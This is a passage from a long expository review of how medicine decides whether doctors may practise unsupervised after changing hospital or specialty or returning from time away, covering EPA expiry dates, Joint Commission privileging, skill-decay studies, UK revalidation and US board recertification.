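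The attending is at a disadvantage too. Chen suggests that working together teaches doctors to interpret a particular colleague's messages, or lack of messages. An attending who knows the resident can take a quiet night as a good sign, but with a newcomer it may also mean that something went wrong and she didn't call.

Suppose, as an invented example, that on her old ward the resident would have got 5% of decisions wrong if left alone, and that she asked for help with four-fifths of those. She then made unassisted errors in 1% of decisions. On the new ward, unfamiliar routines raise the 5% to 6%, and she asks for help with only three-fifths of those, so her rate of unassisted errors rises to 2.4%. It would have been 1.2% if she had still asked for help with four-fifths, so most of the increase comes from her asking for help less reliably. The heart surgery studies can't show whether real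 newcomers behave like this, because their data cover deaths and operations but not calls for help.

### Checking a permission on arrival

Some training programmes now issue a statement of awarded responsibility, a formal record that a trainee may do a particular EPA with less supervision or none. Ten Cate and Favier ask whether such a statement should also apply elsewhere. In their example, a gynaecology programme awards one for "uncomplicated child delivery" after a rotation at a community hospital. The trainee's next rotation is at a university hospital, which has to decide whether to rely on the statement and let the trainee do these deliveries unsupervised.

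Ten Cate and Favier conclude that the university hospital should check whether the statement applies there, and that every new workplace should do the same, including the first job after training. The check may be short, or it may lead to a period of supervision. They argue that even a full written description of an EPA can leave differences between places unresolved. The kind of delivery that counts as uncomplicated at a community hospital, for example, may be rare at a university hospital that takes referrals of women with heart disease or previous caesareans. There is still a good argument for relying on the statement. The first hospital made a careful decision, and if every hospital started from nothing, trainees would spend their rotations proving what they had already proved. Residents who are closely supervised and seldom work alone may also be less prepared when their training ends.

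Transfer is the use in one setting of something learned in another. According to research on the subject, it is likely between similar settings but can't be assumed when the settings differ substantially. It helps the hospital to know how much the new setting differs from the trainee's previous one, but she is badly placed to judge this on her first day.

They propose a conversation at the start of the job. The newcomer and the supervisor go through a list of EPAs, and each says how much supervision the newcomer will need for each one. The two then agree on levels for a fixed period. The invented example below shows what they might agree on for an obstetric trainee, using the five-level scale.

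| Activity | Trainee asks for | Supervisor proposes | Agreed for the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomplicated delivery | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Repair of a minor tear | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Delivery with a vacuum device | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 2 |

The agreement could help more with deference than with skill. Ten Cate and Favier expect that trainees will find it easier to ask for supervision if a signed document already provides for such requests. A trainee who has agreed to level 3 for deliveries isn't admitting a failing when she phones, because both sides planned for the call. The conversation about the agreement is also a natural time to tell her whom to phone.

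The scheme's weak point is that it starts from the newcomer's self-assessment. Ten Cate and Favier concede that self-assessment is difficult without reliable feedback, though they think the exercise could correct mistaken self-images over time. The supervisor isn't much better informed on the first day, so the agreed levels are a cautious guess that should be tested over the following weeks. Ten Cate and Favier present the scheme as a proposal that still needs trials. When they wrote, a study of newly employed vets at Dutch emergency clinics was under way, but it measured stress, wellbeing, job satisfaction and staff turnover, which wouldn't show whether the vets asked for help in time.

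### Changing specialty

A doctor can also change specialty without changing hospital. Suppose an orthopaedic trainee moves to intensive care. She knows the telephone system and many of the staff, but her file is about fractures and joint replacements. Much of it is irrelevant to the new work, even if it is accurate.

A resident at a new hospital may fail to get help for a patient in trouble because she doesn't know whom to call, while a trainee in a new specialty may not recognise the trouble, even if she knows whom to call. Someone who has rarely looked after patients on ventilators doesn't know which small changes come before a collapse, so her good record of asking for help with fractures offers little reassurance.

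Her related experience still has some value. *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience*, a study of 71 heart and chest surgeons over the ten years after a new procedure was introduced, compared practice at that procedure with practice at related ones. Practice at the procedure itself had a larger effect on performance, but the effect was more specific to the hospital where the surgeon had gained the experience. The experience that helps a surgeon most may therefore transfer least well to another hospital. However, these surgeons all worked in one broad field, and moving from surgery to intensive care is a much bigger change.

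The COVID-19 pandemic forced many doctors to take steps of that size at short notice, as hospitals moved them to where the patients were. Few hospitals could measure the results. A review of the first year, *Strengthening the ICUs' human resource‐related responses to Covid‐19*, reports that high-quality evidence didn't yet show that moving staff into intensive care roles outside their usual scope worked. It also reports advice that such staff shouldn't work independently outside that scope unless they have been assessed as competent.

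*Surgeons' involvement in COVID-19 treatment* compares outcomes for 300 inpatients at a Japanese hospital in the first half of 2021. Doctors who weren't respiratory infection specialists treated 160 of them. Surgeons looked after 43 of those 160, and their patients did no worse than the others. The paper concludes that surgeons can do this work without affecting outcomes, but 43 patients are too few to support such a broad claim. Even if none of the 43 had died, the true death rate under surgeons' care could have been as high as about 8%. The surgeons also worked significantly more overtime, so their patients' outcomes may have depended partly on extra effort that they couldn't have kept up indefinitely.

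Other hospitals avoided the problem by giving doctors particular tasks instead of whole new jobs. *Physician Workforce Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic at an Academic Medical Center* reports that 71 of the 104 extra doctors who provided acute care at an American hospital were internists, whose ordinary work was closest to what the patients needed. Paediatricians took patients without COVID-19. Surgeons ran a service that placed lines in veins and arteries, and orthopaedic surgeons helped nurses turn patients face down to improve their oxygen levels. Residents from other fields joined medical and critical care teams under supervision. In effect, the hospital allowed each doctor to do the work that their record still supported.

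British guidance was similar. *COVID-19*, an article for junior doctors sent to critical care, cites a Faculty of Intensive Care Medicine guide under which doctors without previous training would not have to put in breathing tubes but could still interpret test results and insert drips. *Redeployment of the trainee orthopaedic surgeon during COVID-19* summarises British Medical Association guidance that trainees shouldn't have to do anything beyond their level of training or anything they felt uncomfortable doing. An employer can check a trainee's level of training, but the limit based on comfort relies on the trainee to notice discomfort and speak up, and a doctor in an unfamiliar field may feel comfortable because she hasn't seen what can go wrong.

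Many doctors did notice a gap. *Redeployment of ophthalmologists in the United Kingdom during the Coronavirus Disease Pandemic*, a survey of British eye doctors, found that 60% felt adequately trained for their new tasks before they started. Half of those who moved went to COVID-19 wards and almost a third to intensive care. The survey measured confidence, so it can't show whether the confident doctors were the competent ones.

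Senior specialists who changed specialty were often returning to work they had last done many years before. *Preparing for COVID-19* describes refresher workshops at one British hospital trust for doctors whose acute skills had probably faded since they left the emergency wards. If one of these doctors struggled, the hospital couldn't easily have told whether the work was new to her or she had forgotten how to do it.

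### Privileging and its evaluations

An American hospital uses a formal process called privileging to decide which procedures each clinician may perform at that hospital. A national scheme such as board certification covers a specialist's general standing, but the hospital must still decide whether she may do bypasses in its operating rooms. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, sets rules for how they gather the evidence for these decisions.

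The Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* explains that a hospital must closely evaluate every new permission, or privilege, it grants, whether to a newly arrived doctor or to existing staff who want to do something new. The rule therefore covers a change of hospital and a change of specialty. Doctors are not exempt because of their board certification, documented experience or reputation. The hospital must define beforehand what it will review, how and for how long it will monitor the doctor, and when it needs an outside reviewer. Reviewers may watch the doctor work, read charts or talk to colleagues.

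The data must include work at the hospital that grants the privilege. If a doctor does little there, the hospital may add results from another certified hospital where she holds the same privilege, but these can't replace local data. The Pennsylvania findings support this preference for local evidence. However, two hospitals that share a Medicare certification number count as one organisation, so data from either will do, even if their surgical teams have never worked together. Pooling the figures for the surgeon with one death at his main hospital and five at the other would give six deaths in 217 operations, about 2.8%, and hide the difference between the two hospitals.

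The evaluation starts when the hospital grants the privilege, so the doctor already has permission while the hospital collects the evidence. That is reasonable if a colleague observes the first few cases in the operating room. But if the hospital only reviews charts a month later, the evaluation doesn't protect the first patients.

After this period the doctor moves to ongoing professional practice evaluation. Each department chooses which data to collect, the medical staff approves the choice, and the hospital uses the results to continue, limit or revoke privileges. Under the 2026 requirements of the Joint Commission (2025), privileges must be renewed at least every three years, or sooner where the law requires it.

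Those requirements are largely a reorganisation of earlier ones. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) reports that the total number of hospital requirements fell from 1,551 to 774. The focused evaluation moved from standard MS.08.01.01 to MS.18.02.01, and the ongoing one from MS.08.01.03 to MS.18.02.03. Joint Commission's webinar for hospitals, *Accreditation 360* (2025), said that the medical staff chapter contains no new concepts and that expectations remain unchanged from January 2026. Vargas also repeats the rule against exemptions based on certification, experience or reputation.

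In practice, hospitals often fall short. Joint Commission surveyors recorded problems with medical staff standards of all kinds in 973 of 2,076 hospital surveys in 2025. Vargas reports that some hospitals had no evidence of a focused evaluation for newly privileged doctors, and that others used a generic form unrelated to the doctors' privileges. For ongoing evaluation, some hospitals collected the same figures on everyone, such as length of stay and completed records, and nothing specific to anaesthesia or psychiatry. Such a hospital can renew a privilege on schedule without learning much about the work that privilege covers.

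A hospital can follow the rules and still easily miss whether a new doctor defers to colleagues when they should. The Joint Commission's examples of data to review include infection rates, complaints, the appropriateness of tests and the timeliness of paperwork. None of these would reveal that a doctor should have called a colleague but didn't, if the patient did well anyway. The Joint Commission also lists discussions with nurses, consultants and surgical assistants, which could reveal this if the reviewer asked about particular cases in which the newcomer did or didn't seek help.

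The rules do let one hospital rely on another's decision in telemedicine, where a doctor treats patients through a video or data link. The patients' hospital may accept the privileges the doctor holds at her own site if, among other conditions, that site's process for granting them is at least as strict as its own and she has a licence that the patients' state recognises. If the patients' hospital grants her privileges itself, it must also review her work there and tell her own site about any harm her services cause its patients and any complaints about her, for that site's next evaluation of her.

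## Time away from practice and years since training

Old evidence that a doctor can practise unsupervised can stop holding even if she stays at the same hospital and in the same specialty, because she has stopped doing the work for a time or because she trained long ago. The full description of an EPA accounts for time away from practice with an expiry date, so the entrustment lapses if she hasn't practised the activity. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* compares a new graduate to a new car, which the seller guarantees for a set number of years or miles, assuming the owner will maintain it.

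The guide doesn't give a standard expiry period. Some activities need weekly or monthly practice to stay safe, while for others a few years without practice may do little harm. Once the expiry date has passed, the doctor can give up the activity or work under supervision until her colleagues trust her with it again. Ten Cate and Favier give the example of a senior clinician who covers a night shift for a resident and has to do tasks that were once familiar. Her old training programme can set an expiry date but can't stop her from doing these tasks, because it has no power over its graduates. The guide therefore treats the date as a signal, which regulators can enforce or ignore.

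Training programmes have little evidence to help them decide when an entrustment should expire. *Development of entrustable professional activities for family medicine in South Africa* (Mash, Jenkins and Naidoo, 2024) describes a national set of 22 EPAs for trainee family doctors, covering work as different as giving anaesthetics and leading a clinical team. Each has an expiry date, but an entrustment will usually last until the end of the training programme. This rule is practical for a training committee, but it doesn't reflect how fast each skill fades, and it doesn't help with a family doctor who stops giving anaesthetics at 40 and wants to start again at 43.

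### An anaesthetist goes back to treating children

In *“Best Before…” and “Use By…” dates in relation to Entrustable Professional Activities* (February 2026), Jonker, an anaesthetist in Utrecht, described returning to paediatric anaesthesia after two and a half years away. He had worked in the field for more than a decade when, in 2022, a teaching role cut into his clinical time and he kept only his adult patients. The hospital later ran short of staff and asked him to fill gaps in the children's schedule. On his first day back, he suggested to the coordinating anaesthetist that he should work at supervision level 3, with a colleague available outside the room, but the coordinator laughed it off.

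Jonker compares expiry dates with the two kinds of date on food. Food past its "best before" date may have lost some flavour but is still safe, whereas food past its "use by" date may be dangerous even if it looks and smells fine. A doctor past a "best before" date would have lost some finesse but could still do the work adequately under the right conditions. A doctor past a "use by" date shouldn't do it alone, however capable she seems.

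He places his own return in the first group because he knew the nurses and the equipment and worked in the daytime with plenty of people around. But he argues that "use by" is the relevant standard for EPAs, because patients' safety depends on the entrustment.

After a "best before" date, a hospital might give the doctor simple cases and make sure a colleague is nearby, whereas after a "use by" date it would withdraw the permission until somebody had watched her work. To set either date, the hospital would need to know how quickly the skill fades. Jonker reports that no evidence supports a half-life for entrustment decisions, and that the period would probably differ between activities.

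It would probably differ between doctors too. Jonker expects that someone who stops just after reaching the required level will lose more skill than someone who stops after years of practice. One of the nurses suggested that his work with adults had preserved some of his paediatric skill. A single date for everyone doesn't account for either point. But his account is one doctor's recollection and includes no test of his skills, so it can't show whether the coordinator was right to laugh.

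### Heart surgeons after a few days away

The largest dataset on interrupted practice covers much shorter gaps. Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014), in *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, studied 188 surgeons who performed 56,315 bypass operations in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. For each operation, they counted the days since the surgeon had last operated on any inpatient. They then compared each surgeon's results after longer and shorter gaps, adjusting for the patients' age and illnesses and for the number of bypasses the surgeon and the hospital had done in the previous year.

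Each extra day a surgeon spent away was associated with a slightly higher risk that the patient would die in hospital. The increase was larger for emergency patients and for patients of high-volume surgeons (at least 100 bypasses a year).

| Patients | Added risk of death per extra day away | Relative to the group's average risk |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.067 percentage points | 2.5% |
| Emergency admissions | 0.20 points | 5.0% |
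| All patients of high-volume surgeons | 0.17 points | 6.8% |
| Emergency admissions treated by high-volume surgeons | 0.398 points | 11.4% |

Each day away means about 7 more deaths per 10,000 operations overall, about 20 for emergency patients, and about 40 for patients of high-volume surgeons.

As in Chen's study of ward doctors, the emergency patients provide the better test, because a rota fixed in advance largely decides who treats them. With planned operations, a surgeon just back from a break might start with her healthiest patients, which would hide a loss of skill, or with the sickest, which would exaggerate it. But emergency patients are more seriously ill, so the same lapse is more likely to kill them. The larger figure for emergency patients may therefore reflect how ill they are as well as the fairer comparison.

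Hockenberry and Helmchen also found no clear link between how long a surgeon had been away and how many illnesses patients had or whether they had had a heart attack. Another possible explanation is that many short gaps include a weekend, when a hospital may run differently. The researchers couldn't test this in Pennsylvania because the data left out the day of the week to protect patients' privacy, but an earlier study of bypass surgery in Taiwan had found that weekends didn't account for the effect.

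Days since a surgeon's last inpatient operation of any kind predicted deaths better than days since the last bypass. Other surgery seems to have kept the surgeons in practice, and Jonker's colleague supposed that adult anaesthesia had done the same for him. An expiry date based only on the named activity could therefore come too early for a doctor who has been doing similar work.

The average gap in these results was two days, and most of the surgeons had operated within the past seven. Multiplying 0.067 by 365 would predict that a year's leave adds 24 percentage points to a patient's risk of death, which is hard to believe. The Taiwanese results suggest that the harm per day shrinks as the gap grows. Compared with breaks of up to two days, breaks of 3 to 14 days raised mortality by 11 to 14%, and breaks of more than 15 days raised it by 22%. The Pennsylvania paper, which had not been peer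 reviewed, gives us reason to take even short gaps seriously, but its estimate is unreliable for long ones.

### Months and years without practice

Most research on longer gaps tests people some months after a training course, and many of them have been working in the meantime. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* (Main and Anderson, 2023) reviewed 12 studies as evidence for rules on how recently a health worker must have practised, and only one dealt specifically with people who had been away from the work. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* (Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues, 2026) found 37 studies of hands-on procedures, again mostly follow-ups to training. The two reviews give very different intervals for different skills.

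| Skill | What retesting found | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency airway care and defibrillation | Decline 4 to 6 months after training | Main and Anderson |
| Keyhole surgery | Decline after 6 to 8 months | Main and Anderson |
| Inserting a dialysis catheter | No decline until after a year | Main and Anderson |
| Bedside ultrasound | Skill scores rose from 36 to 72 with training and were 2 to 7 points lower after 8 months | Main and Anderson |
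| Placing a central line with ultrasound | Improvement still present after 12 months in 28 attending physicians | Oskar and colleagues |
| Resuscitating children | Decline from 6 months, with no benefit of training left after 4 years | Oskar and colleagues |
| Chest compressions and rescue breaths | No difference between emergency doctors with recent training and those without, even beyond 2 years | Oskar and colleagues |

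How far these intervals apply to a clinician depends on experience. Someone who learned keyhole surgery on a simulator in a week has much less to draw on than someone who has done it for ten years. In the one comparison Main and Anderson found, experienced surgeons had kept most of what they learned in a keyhole surgery course after 18 months, while novices had returned to their starting level somewhere between 6 and 18 months. The good result for chest compressions may also be partly due to practice, since emergency doctors resuscitate people at work.

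The one study of a real absence surveyed British eye surgeons. In 2020 the pandemic halted their cataract operations for about eight months. Afterwards, 29% reported difficulties in operating, and those with less experience reported them more often. Only one in nine had made a formal plan before returning. These are the surgeons' own reports. Nobody tested the surgeons, so we don't know how many had difficulties they didn't notice.

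Main and Anderson describe an older American study of 62 doctors who had been away for longer and were tested in a programme for people re-entering practice. Fifteen of them, about a quarter, were ready to work with little or no further education. Another 43 needed a structured course, and 4 needed training at the level of a residency. Those who were older or had been away longer did worse. But without scores from before they left, we can't tell how much they had lost and how much they had never known. Doctors who enter such a programme may also differ from those who go back to work without one.

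*Decay of Competence with Extended Research Absences During Residency Training* (Gawad, Allen and Fowler, 2019) gives a more precise estimate. The paper concerns residents who cut back sharply on clinical work for six months or more to do research, then usually return as though nothing had interrupted their training. It quotes an effect size of −0.92 after 365 days without practice, meaning that average performance had fallen by almost a full standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who had been in the middle of the group would now perform like someone who had been near the bottom fifth.

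Gawad and colleagues attribute this figure to military research on surgical skills, but the 1998 paper they cite is a general review of how people forget many kinds of skills. The figure is therefore a reasonable warning about long gaps but a weak basis for predicting what a particular surgeon will have lost. Their own search found only five studies of residents on research leave, all in general surgery and all based on what people thought had happened. In one, 63% of residents said their technical skills had declined. In another, most of the teaching surgeons agreed that residents returned with less technical skill. Residents expected to lose most on complex tasks, such as joining two ends of bowel, and less on simple ones, such as inserting a urinary catheter. Those who had kept operating during on-call shifts were more confident about the complex tasks.

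The newer review in emergency medicine shows that much of the evidence is still missing. Only 5 of the 37 studies were confined to attending physicians, who most often work unsupervised, and only 2 followed anyone for more than a year. Nearly all the studies used simulation, and most took place in teaching hospitals. Researchers usually retested the skill on a convenient date instead of testing repeatedly until it faded. No study covered lumbar puncture, which emergency doctors in the United States must learn, so a hospital would have to guess how long competence in that procedure lasts.

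Main and Anderson found no agreement on how long an absence should be before a returning practitioner takes a test, but this doesn't show that short absences are harmless. *Evidence for continuing professional development standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a companion review, found no direct evidence that missing a year or two of continuing education lowers competence, but concluded that it couldn't recommend exemptions on that basis. No study has yet settled the question either way.

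### What lasts for decades

Other evidence suggests that some differences between doctors persist long after training. Asch and colleagues (2009) studied whether patient outcomes could be used to judge the obstetrics programmes where doctors trained. They analysed 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007 by 4,124 obstetricians from 107 programmes. They measured the rates of nine maternal complications, including tears, haemorrhage and infection, and adjusted them for differences between patients, hospitals and doctors.

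Women whose obstetrician came from a programme in the top fifth had a 10.3% risk of a major complication, against 13.6% for the bottom fifth. Programmes that did well on one type of complication tended to do well on the others, which makes it less likely that the ranking was due to chance. The ranking was not associated with residents' licensing examination scores, so those examinations didn't detect whatever separated the programmes.

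This is strong evidence that where a doctor trained can help predict results years later, but it doesn't show that the training caused the difference, since good programmes may attract people who would have done well anywhere. The study covered only two states and left out the babies' health. In another MDedge report, Asch cautions that the obstetricians had trained at very different times, and that a hospital's programme might have differed between the 1960s and the 1990s.

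These obstetricians had also kept delivering babies, so the results are compatible with the studies of absence. A difference can last for decades among people who keep practising and still shrink or vanish among people who stop, and an expiry date applies only to those who stop.

However, *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* warns that skill can decline through prolonged routine practice as well as through disuse, citing a 2005 systematic review by Choudhry and colleagues on clinical experience and quality of care. Expiry dates and rules on recent practice wouldn't catch this kind of decline in a doctor who does the activity every week.

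Differences between training programmes can last even if doctors' results worsen with years in practice. Suppose, to invent an example, that one obstetrician's patients have complications in 10% of deliveries and another's in 13%, and that twenty years later the figures are 12% and 15%. The first is still better by the same margin, so her early record correctly predicted how the two would compare. But if a hospital allowed unsupervised work only at rates up to 11%, her early record would mislead it, because she is now above the limit. Studies like Asch's compare doctors with one another, whereas permission to work alone depends on a doctor's own complication rate.

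Studies that relate experience to performance vary greatly in their results, partly because the standard of care and the mix of patients change during a long career. Some doctors may do exactly what they did at thirty, just as well, after better treatments have arrived. Their skill hasn't faded, so repeating the old test would show no decline, but that test is based on a standard of care their colleagues no longer follow.

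### Whether a returning doctor still asks for help

All this evidence concerns skill, knowledge or patients' outcomes. The EPA guide likewise justifies expiry dates as a safeguard against fading skill and knowledge. But the original permission also relied on the doctor's deference, and it would be useful to know whether deference fades at the same rate, more slowly or not at all.

One reason to expect it to last is that, according to the guide, knowledge and skill mostly belong to a particular activity, while attitudes tend to apply across many. A doctor who gives up one activity but keeps working, as Jonker did, has daily chances to notice her limits and consult colleagues, unlike someone who leaves medicine altogether for three years.

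The ability to recognise trouble, which is part of deference, may be less durable. Hockenberry and Helmchen reasoned that a surgeon who had grown slower or clumsier would still see complications but would need more time and tests to treat them, so costs would rise. If the surgeon had begun to miss complications, more patients would die but costs would fall, because the missed complications would go untreated. Costs fell by about 0.6% for each extra day away, and by 1.4% among emergency patients of high-volume surgeons, even after adjustment for whether the patient died.

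If that explanation is right, the surgeons had become less alert to danger within days, and a surgeon who doesn't notice a complication can't ask anyone about it. But hospital bills don't record what a surgeon noticed or who called whom. Hockenberry and Helmchen acknowledge that the data couldn't separate attention from dexterity or from the ability to manage a team.

Main and Anderson list common worries among people returning to work, including lost skills, low confidence and what colleagues will think of them. Low confidence might lead a returning doctor to ask for help more often, while fear of looking incompetent might stop her from asking. Confidence is also an unreliable sign of who needs help. In one small trial that Oskar and colleagues include, residents' self-confidence was a poor guide to their skill at placing a breathing tube.

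A doctor returning from leave may be less safe even if she asks for help as reliably as before, because she may make more mistakes on her own. Suppose that before her leave she would have got 4% of decisions wrong on her own and asked for help with three-quarters of those, leaving unassisted errors in 1% of decisions. If she would get 8% wrong when she returns, asking for help with the same proportion leaves unassisted errors in 2%. To get back to 1%, she would have to ask about seven-eighths of the decisions she would get wrong, including some that she used to make correctly by herself.

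Very little research tracks deference itself over time. Oskar and colleagues deliberately excluded studies of decision-making, communication and teamwork. Gawad and colleagues note that the decay of communication, leadership and teamwork remains understudied. The closest measure of behaviour in their review comes from 36 surgical residents on research leave, who repaired a piece of bowel in a simulation with an assistant. Residents who thought their skills had declined less gave the assistant more instructions. But directing an assistant is quite different from calling a senior colleague, and the study compared residents with each other, so it doesn't show how any of them had changed. None of the reviews describes a study that recorded doctors' calls for help before and after an absence.

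Such a study wouldn't be hard to design. Before going on leave, a resident would work through a set of simulated night-time cases, some of which she could handle alone and some of which needed a senior colleague. She would do a matched set in her first week back and another three months later. The researchers would record whether she called the senior colleague, how soon, and how often she called without needing to. They would also ask her to commit to a decision before each call, to separate a change in her skill from a change in willingness to ask.

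Until somebody does this, the cautious course is for returning practitioners to begin with less complex work and take on the rest after an assessment on the job, as Main and Anderson suggest. To cover deference, the assessor would need to see some cases in which the right decision is to call for help. The hospital would also do well to set the level of supervision before the first day back. Jonker recognised that he might need help and asked for it, but his colleague laughed and decided he didn't need it.

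## Revalidation and continuing certification of doctors

Regulators and specialty boards take longer to judge a doctor than Jonker's colleague, who judged him in a moment on the ward, and they judge every doctor, including those who have never been away. In the United Kingdom, revalidation periodically confirms that a doctor remains fit to practise. In the United States, specialists keep their board certification through continuing certification, formerly called maintenance of certification. Unlike privileging, both schemes concern a doctor's general standing.

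### How a UK doctor revalidates

The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses the UK's doctors, introduced revalidation in December 2012. A doctor collects evidence about her own work and discusses it every year with a trained appraiser, normally without sitting an examination. A senior doctor tells the GMC, usually once every five years, whether the appraised doctor should keep her licence.

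The GMC's *Guidance on supporting information for revalidation guide* lists six kinds of evidence that she must collect and reflect on:

- continuing professional development, such as courses and reading
- work to improve the quality of care
- significant events, in which a patient came to harm or could have
- feedback from patients
- feedback from colleagues
- complaints and compliments

A doctor must also state in her portfolio where she has worked since her last appraisal and describe the full scope of her practice. An appraiser should therefore be able to see that a hospital surgeon has started a private clinic on Saturdays.

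A doctor must formally survey her patients and colleagues at least once in each revalidation cycle. If her workplace has no system for surveying patients, the General Medical Council (GMC) suggests that a colleague approach consecutive patients or a random sample, so that she doesn't select patients who are grateful to her. She chooses the colleagues herself, but the GMC tells her to choose impartially, include people who aren't doctors, and be ready to explain her choice to the appraiser.

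A doctor's responsible officer is a senior doctor who reports to the GMC and usually works at the organisation where the doctor does most of her practice. Under the GMC's *Guidance for doctors*, the officer makes one of three recommendations by a fixed date. By recommending revalidation, the officer declares that the doctor is up to date and fit to practise. Recommending deferral gives her more time, for example because she had good reason not to finish her portfolio, and doesn't affect her licence. A recommendation of non-engagement means that she hasn't taken part properly in revalidation. If the GMC accepts this recommendation, it begins to withdraw her licence, and she can appeal.

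Deferral is common. The GMC funded a group of researchers, UMbRELLA, to evaluate the scheme. Their report, *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (2018), covers decisions made up to January 2017 about doctors who still held a licence. It counts about 158,000 revalidations, 45,000 deferrals for insufficient evidence, 1,800 deferrals because a local process was unfinished, and 254 decisions for non-engagement. So in more than a fifth of decisions the evidence was incomplete, though the doctor may have been as competent as ever. Trainees had more than three times the odds of deferral that specialists had. Women also had higher odds than men, and doctors from ethnic minorities had higher odds than white doctors. Deferral probably depends in part on how easily a doctor can gather the evidence.

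The responsible officer may know the doctor only from that file. Most officers told UMbRELLA that they reviewed the documents personally, but one with 3,500 doctors said most of the doctors were just names on a screen. The file can also have gaps. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Appraisal and revalidation mythbusters* explains that a doctor doesn't need five appraisals and that her officer can approve ones she missed because of maternity or sick leave. An officer could therefore recommend a doctor who has just returned from a year away, largely on evidence from before she left.

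### What revalidation has changed

In UMbRELLA's 2015 survey, 42.4% of doctors who had been through an appraisal said that the latest one had led them to change their practice, behaviour or learning. Many of the changes were to how they kept up to date. A few were clinical; one surgeon, for example, altered his technique slightly and reported less blood loss. More than 26,000 doctors responded, but MDDUS's *Revalidation “starting to have an impact” says GMC* (2016), a news report from a medical defence organisation, gives the response rate as 16%, so those who replied may not be typical. Nobody checked whether the changes they described helped patients.

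The appraisers surveyed had together appraised 30,536 doctors in a year. They had formally passed on concerns about 1.7% of these doctors and had lesser concerns about another 5.2%, most of which they resolved during the appraisal. We can't tell how many problems they missed. If appraisal caught problems early, employers should eventually refer fewer doctors to the GMC. Referrals rose before 2012 and then fell back to their pre-2009 level, but UMbRELLA found no statistical evidence that early detection had reduced them.

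Archer, Bloor and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the development of medical revalidation in England*, examined about 100 closed cases of concern about general practitioners. Most had begun with a patient's complaint, and appraisal had rarely revealed a concern. About half of the cases ended with a recommendation to discuss the matter at the doctor's next appraisal, but nobody had a way to check that this happened.

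Archer and colleagues also tested whether revalidation improved hospital care, using English records from 2008 to 2015 for six conditions and operations, including heart attack, stroke and hip replacement. Consultants (fully trained specialists) had different revalidation dates, so the researchers could look for a change in each consultant's results around that date. This helps separate the effect of revalidation from other changes in 2012. Deaths were falling for all six conditions and operations, but revalidation made no detectable difference to deaths or readmissions, even among consultants whose results had been poor before.

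This is only weak evidence that revalidation does nothing. Doctors and hospitals together accounted for at most 11% of the variation in patients' outcomes, except for length of stay after a hip replacement, so even a real improvement in doctors might barely change the death rate. But the government had justified the scheme partly by predicting large gains for patients, and Archer and colleagues found no support for those predictions and could not show that revalidation was cost-effective. The GMC responded to the UMbRELLA findings by saying that it was still early and that most doctors now had regular appraisals, which helped with local concerns.

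The main burden is the time it takes doctors. *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* (Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which doctors reported spending an average of 26.4 hours on their latest appraisal. Five such appraisals would take 132 hours, or more than three working weeks. The GMC revised its guidance in 2018 after similar complaints. According to MDDUS's *GMC updates revalidation guidance to address concerns* (2018), the new version explains how to balance quality against quantity and states that the GMC sets no minimum or maximum amount of evidence.

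Some doctors may have left rather than go through revalidation. Gutacker and colleagues followed 19,334 consultants in English hospitals. While waiting for their first recommendation, consultants stopped clinical work in the National Health Service (NHS) at 2.33 times the pre-revalidation rate, after adjustment for age, sex, specialty and workload. After a positive recommendation, the rate fell to 1.85 times the pre-revalidation rate, rather than returning to normal as the researchers had expected. Either the burden of revalidation was still making doctors leave, or something else had changed in those years.

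These departures could have raised the average standard of care without any doctor getting better at the job, if the worst doctors left, or harmed patients, if the best did. Gutacker and colleagues compared death rates among the patients of doctors who left and doctors who stayed, and found no significant difference after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

### Continuing certification in the United States

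The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) used to issue certificates that never expired. Specialists who certified from 1990 onwards had to renew every ten years, mainly by passing an examination. An examination once a decade tests only a small sample of what a doctor knows and does not show what she forgets between examinations.

In 2022 ABIM introduced the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as an alternative to its ten-yearly examination, which doctors can still choose to take. A doctor who chooses the new assessment receives 30 questions each quarter for five years, has about four minutes for each, and learns soon afterwards whether she was right. At the end of the five years, ABIM decides whether she has passed. The American Board of Anesthesiology replaced its ten-yearly examination in 2016 with MOCA Minute, which also has 30 questions a quarter but allows one minute for each.

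In Kane's terms, the new format strengthens generalisation, because up to 600 questions over five years cover more topics and occasions than a one-day exam can. Extrapolation from answers to patient care is as uncertain as before.

ABIM's 1990 rule change created a natural experiment, because doctors who had certified before it kept their certificates for life, while those who certified later had to renew. Gray and colleagues (2014) used Medicare records to compare how results changed for nearly a thousand internists who certified in 1989 and a similar number who certified in 1991, once the renewal requirement took effect. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care can often prevent rose about equally in both groups. Costs grew by $167 less per patient in the group that had to renew, about 2.5% of the average cost.

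Hayes and colleagues (2014) studied 105 internists at four hospitals for military veterans, of whom 71 had time-limited certificates and 34 had lifetime certificates. They found no significant difference between the two groups across ten measures of routine care, such as control of blood pressure and diabetes. Because one group had only 34 doctors, the study could have missed a modest difference.

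Both studies are about the effect of requiring renewal. The results on whether exam scores predict care are more favourable to the boards. In a 2021 study, Gray and colleagues grouped about 1,400 internists by how well they had answered questions about diagnosis when they recertified, then looked at Medicare patients who had come to them with problems that are easily misdiagnosed. Patients of the top third of doctors had 2.9 fewer deaths within 90 days per 1,000 visits than patients of the bottom third. So the exam may identify better doctors even if requiring them to take it doesn't improve them.

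The comparison may still reflect a selection effect, since doctors who prepare well for examinations may also be more careful with patients or work in better-run practices. Adjusting for differences in patients and practices can reduce this problem but can't remove it. Several researchers in both of Gray's studies worked for ABIM, which has an interest in the results.

Cost has been at least as contentious in the United States as in Britain. In 2015 Sandhu and colleagues estimated that ABIM's requirements would cost an internist an average of $23,607 over ten years, about nine-tenths of it the value of her time. ABIM apologised to its doctors the same year and suspended several requirements, including one to assess their own practice. This reduced the burden but made the scheme depend more on knowledge questions, which are further from a doctor's work with patients.

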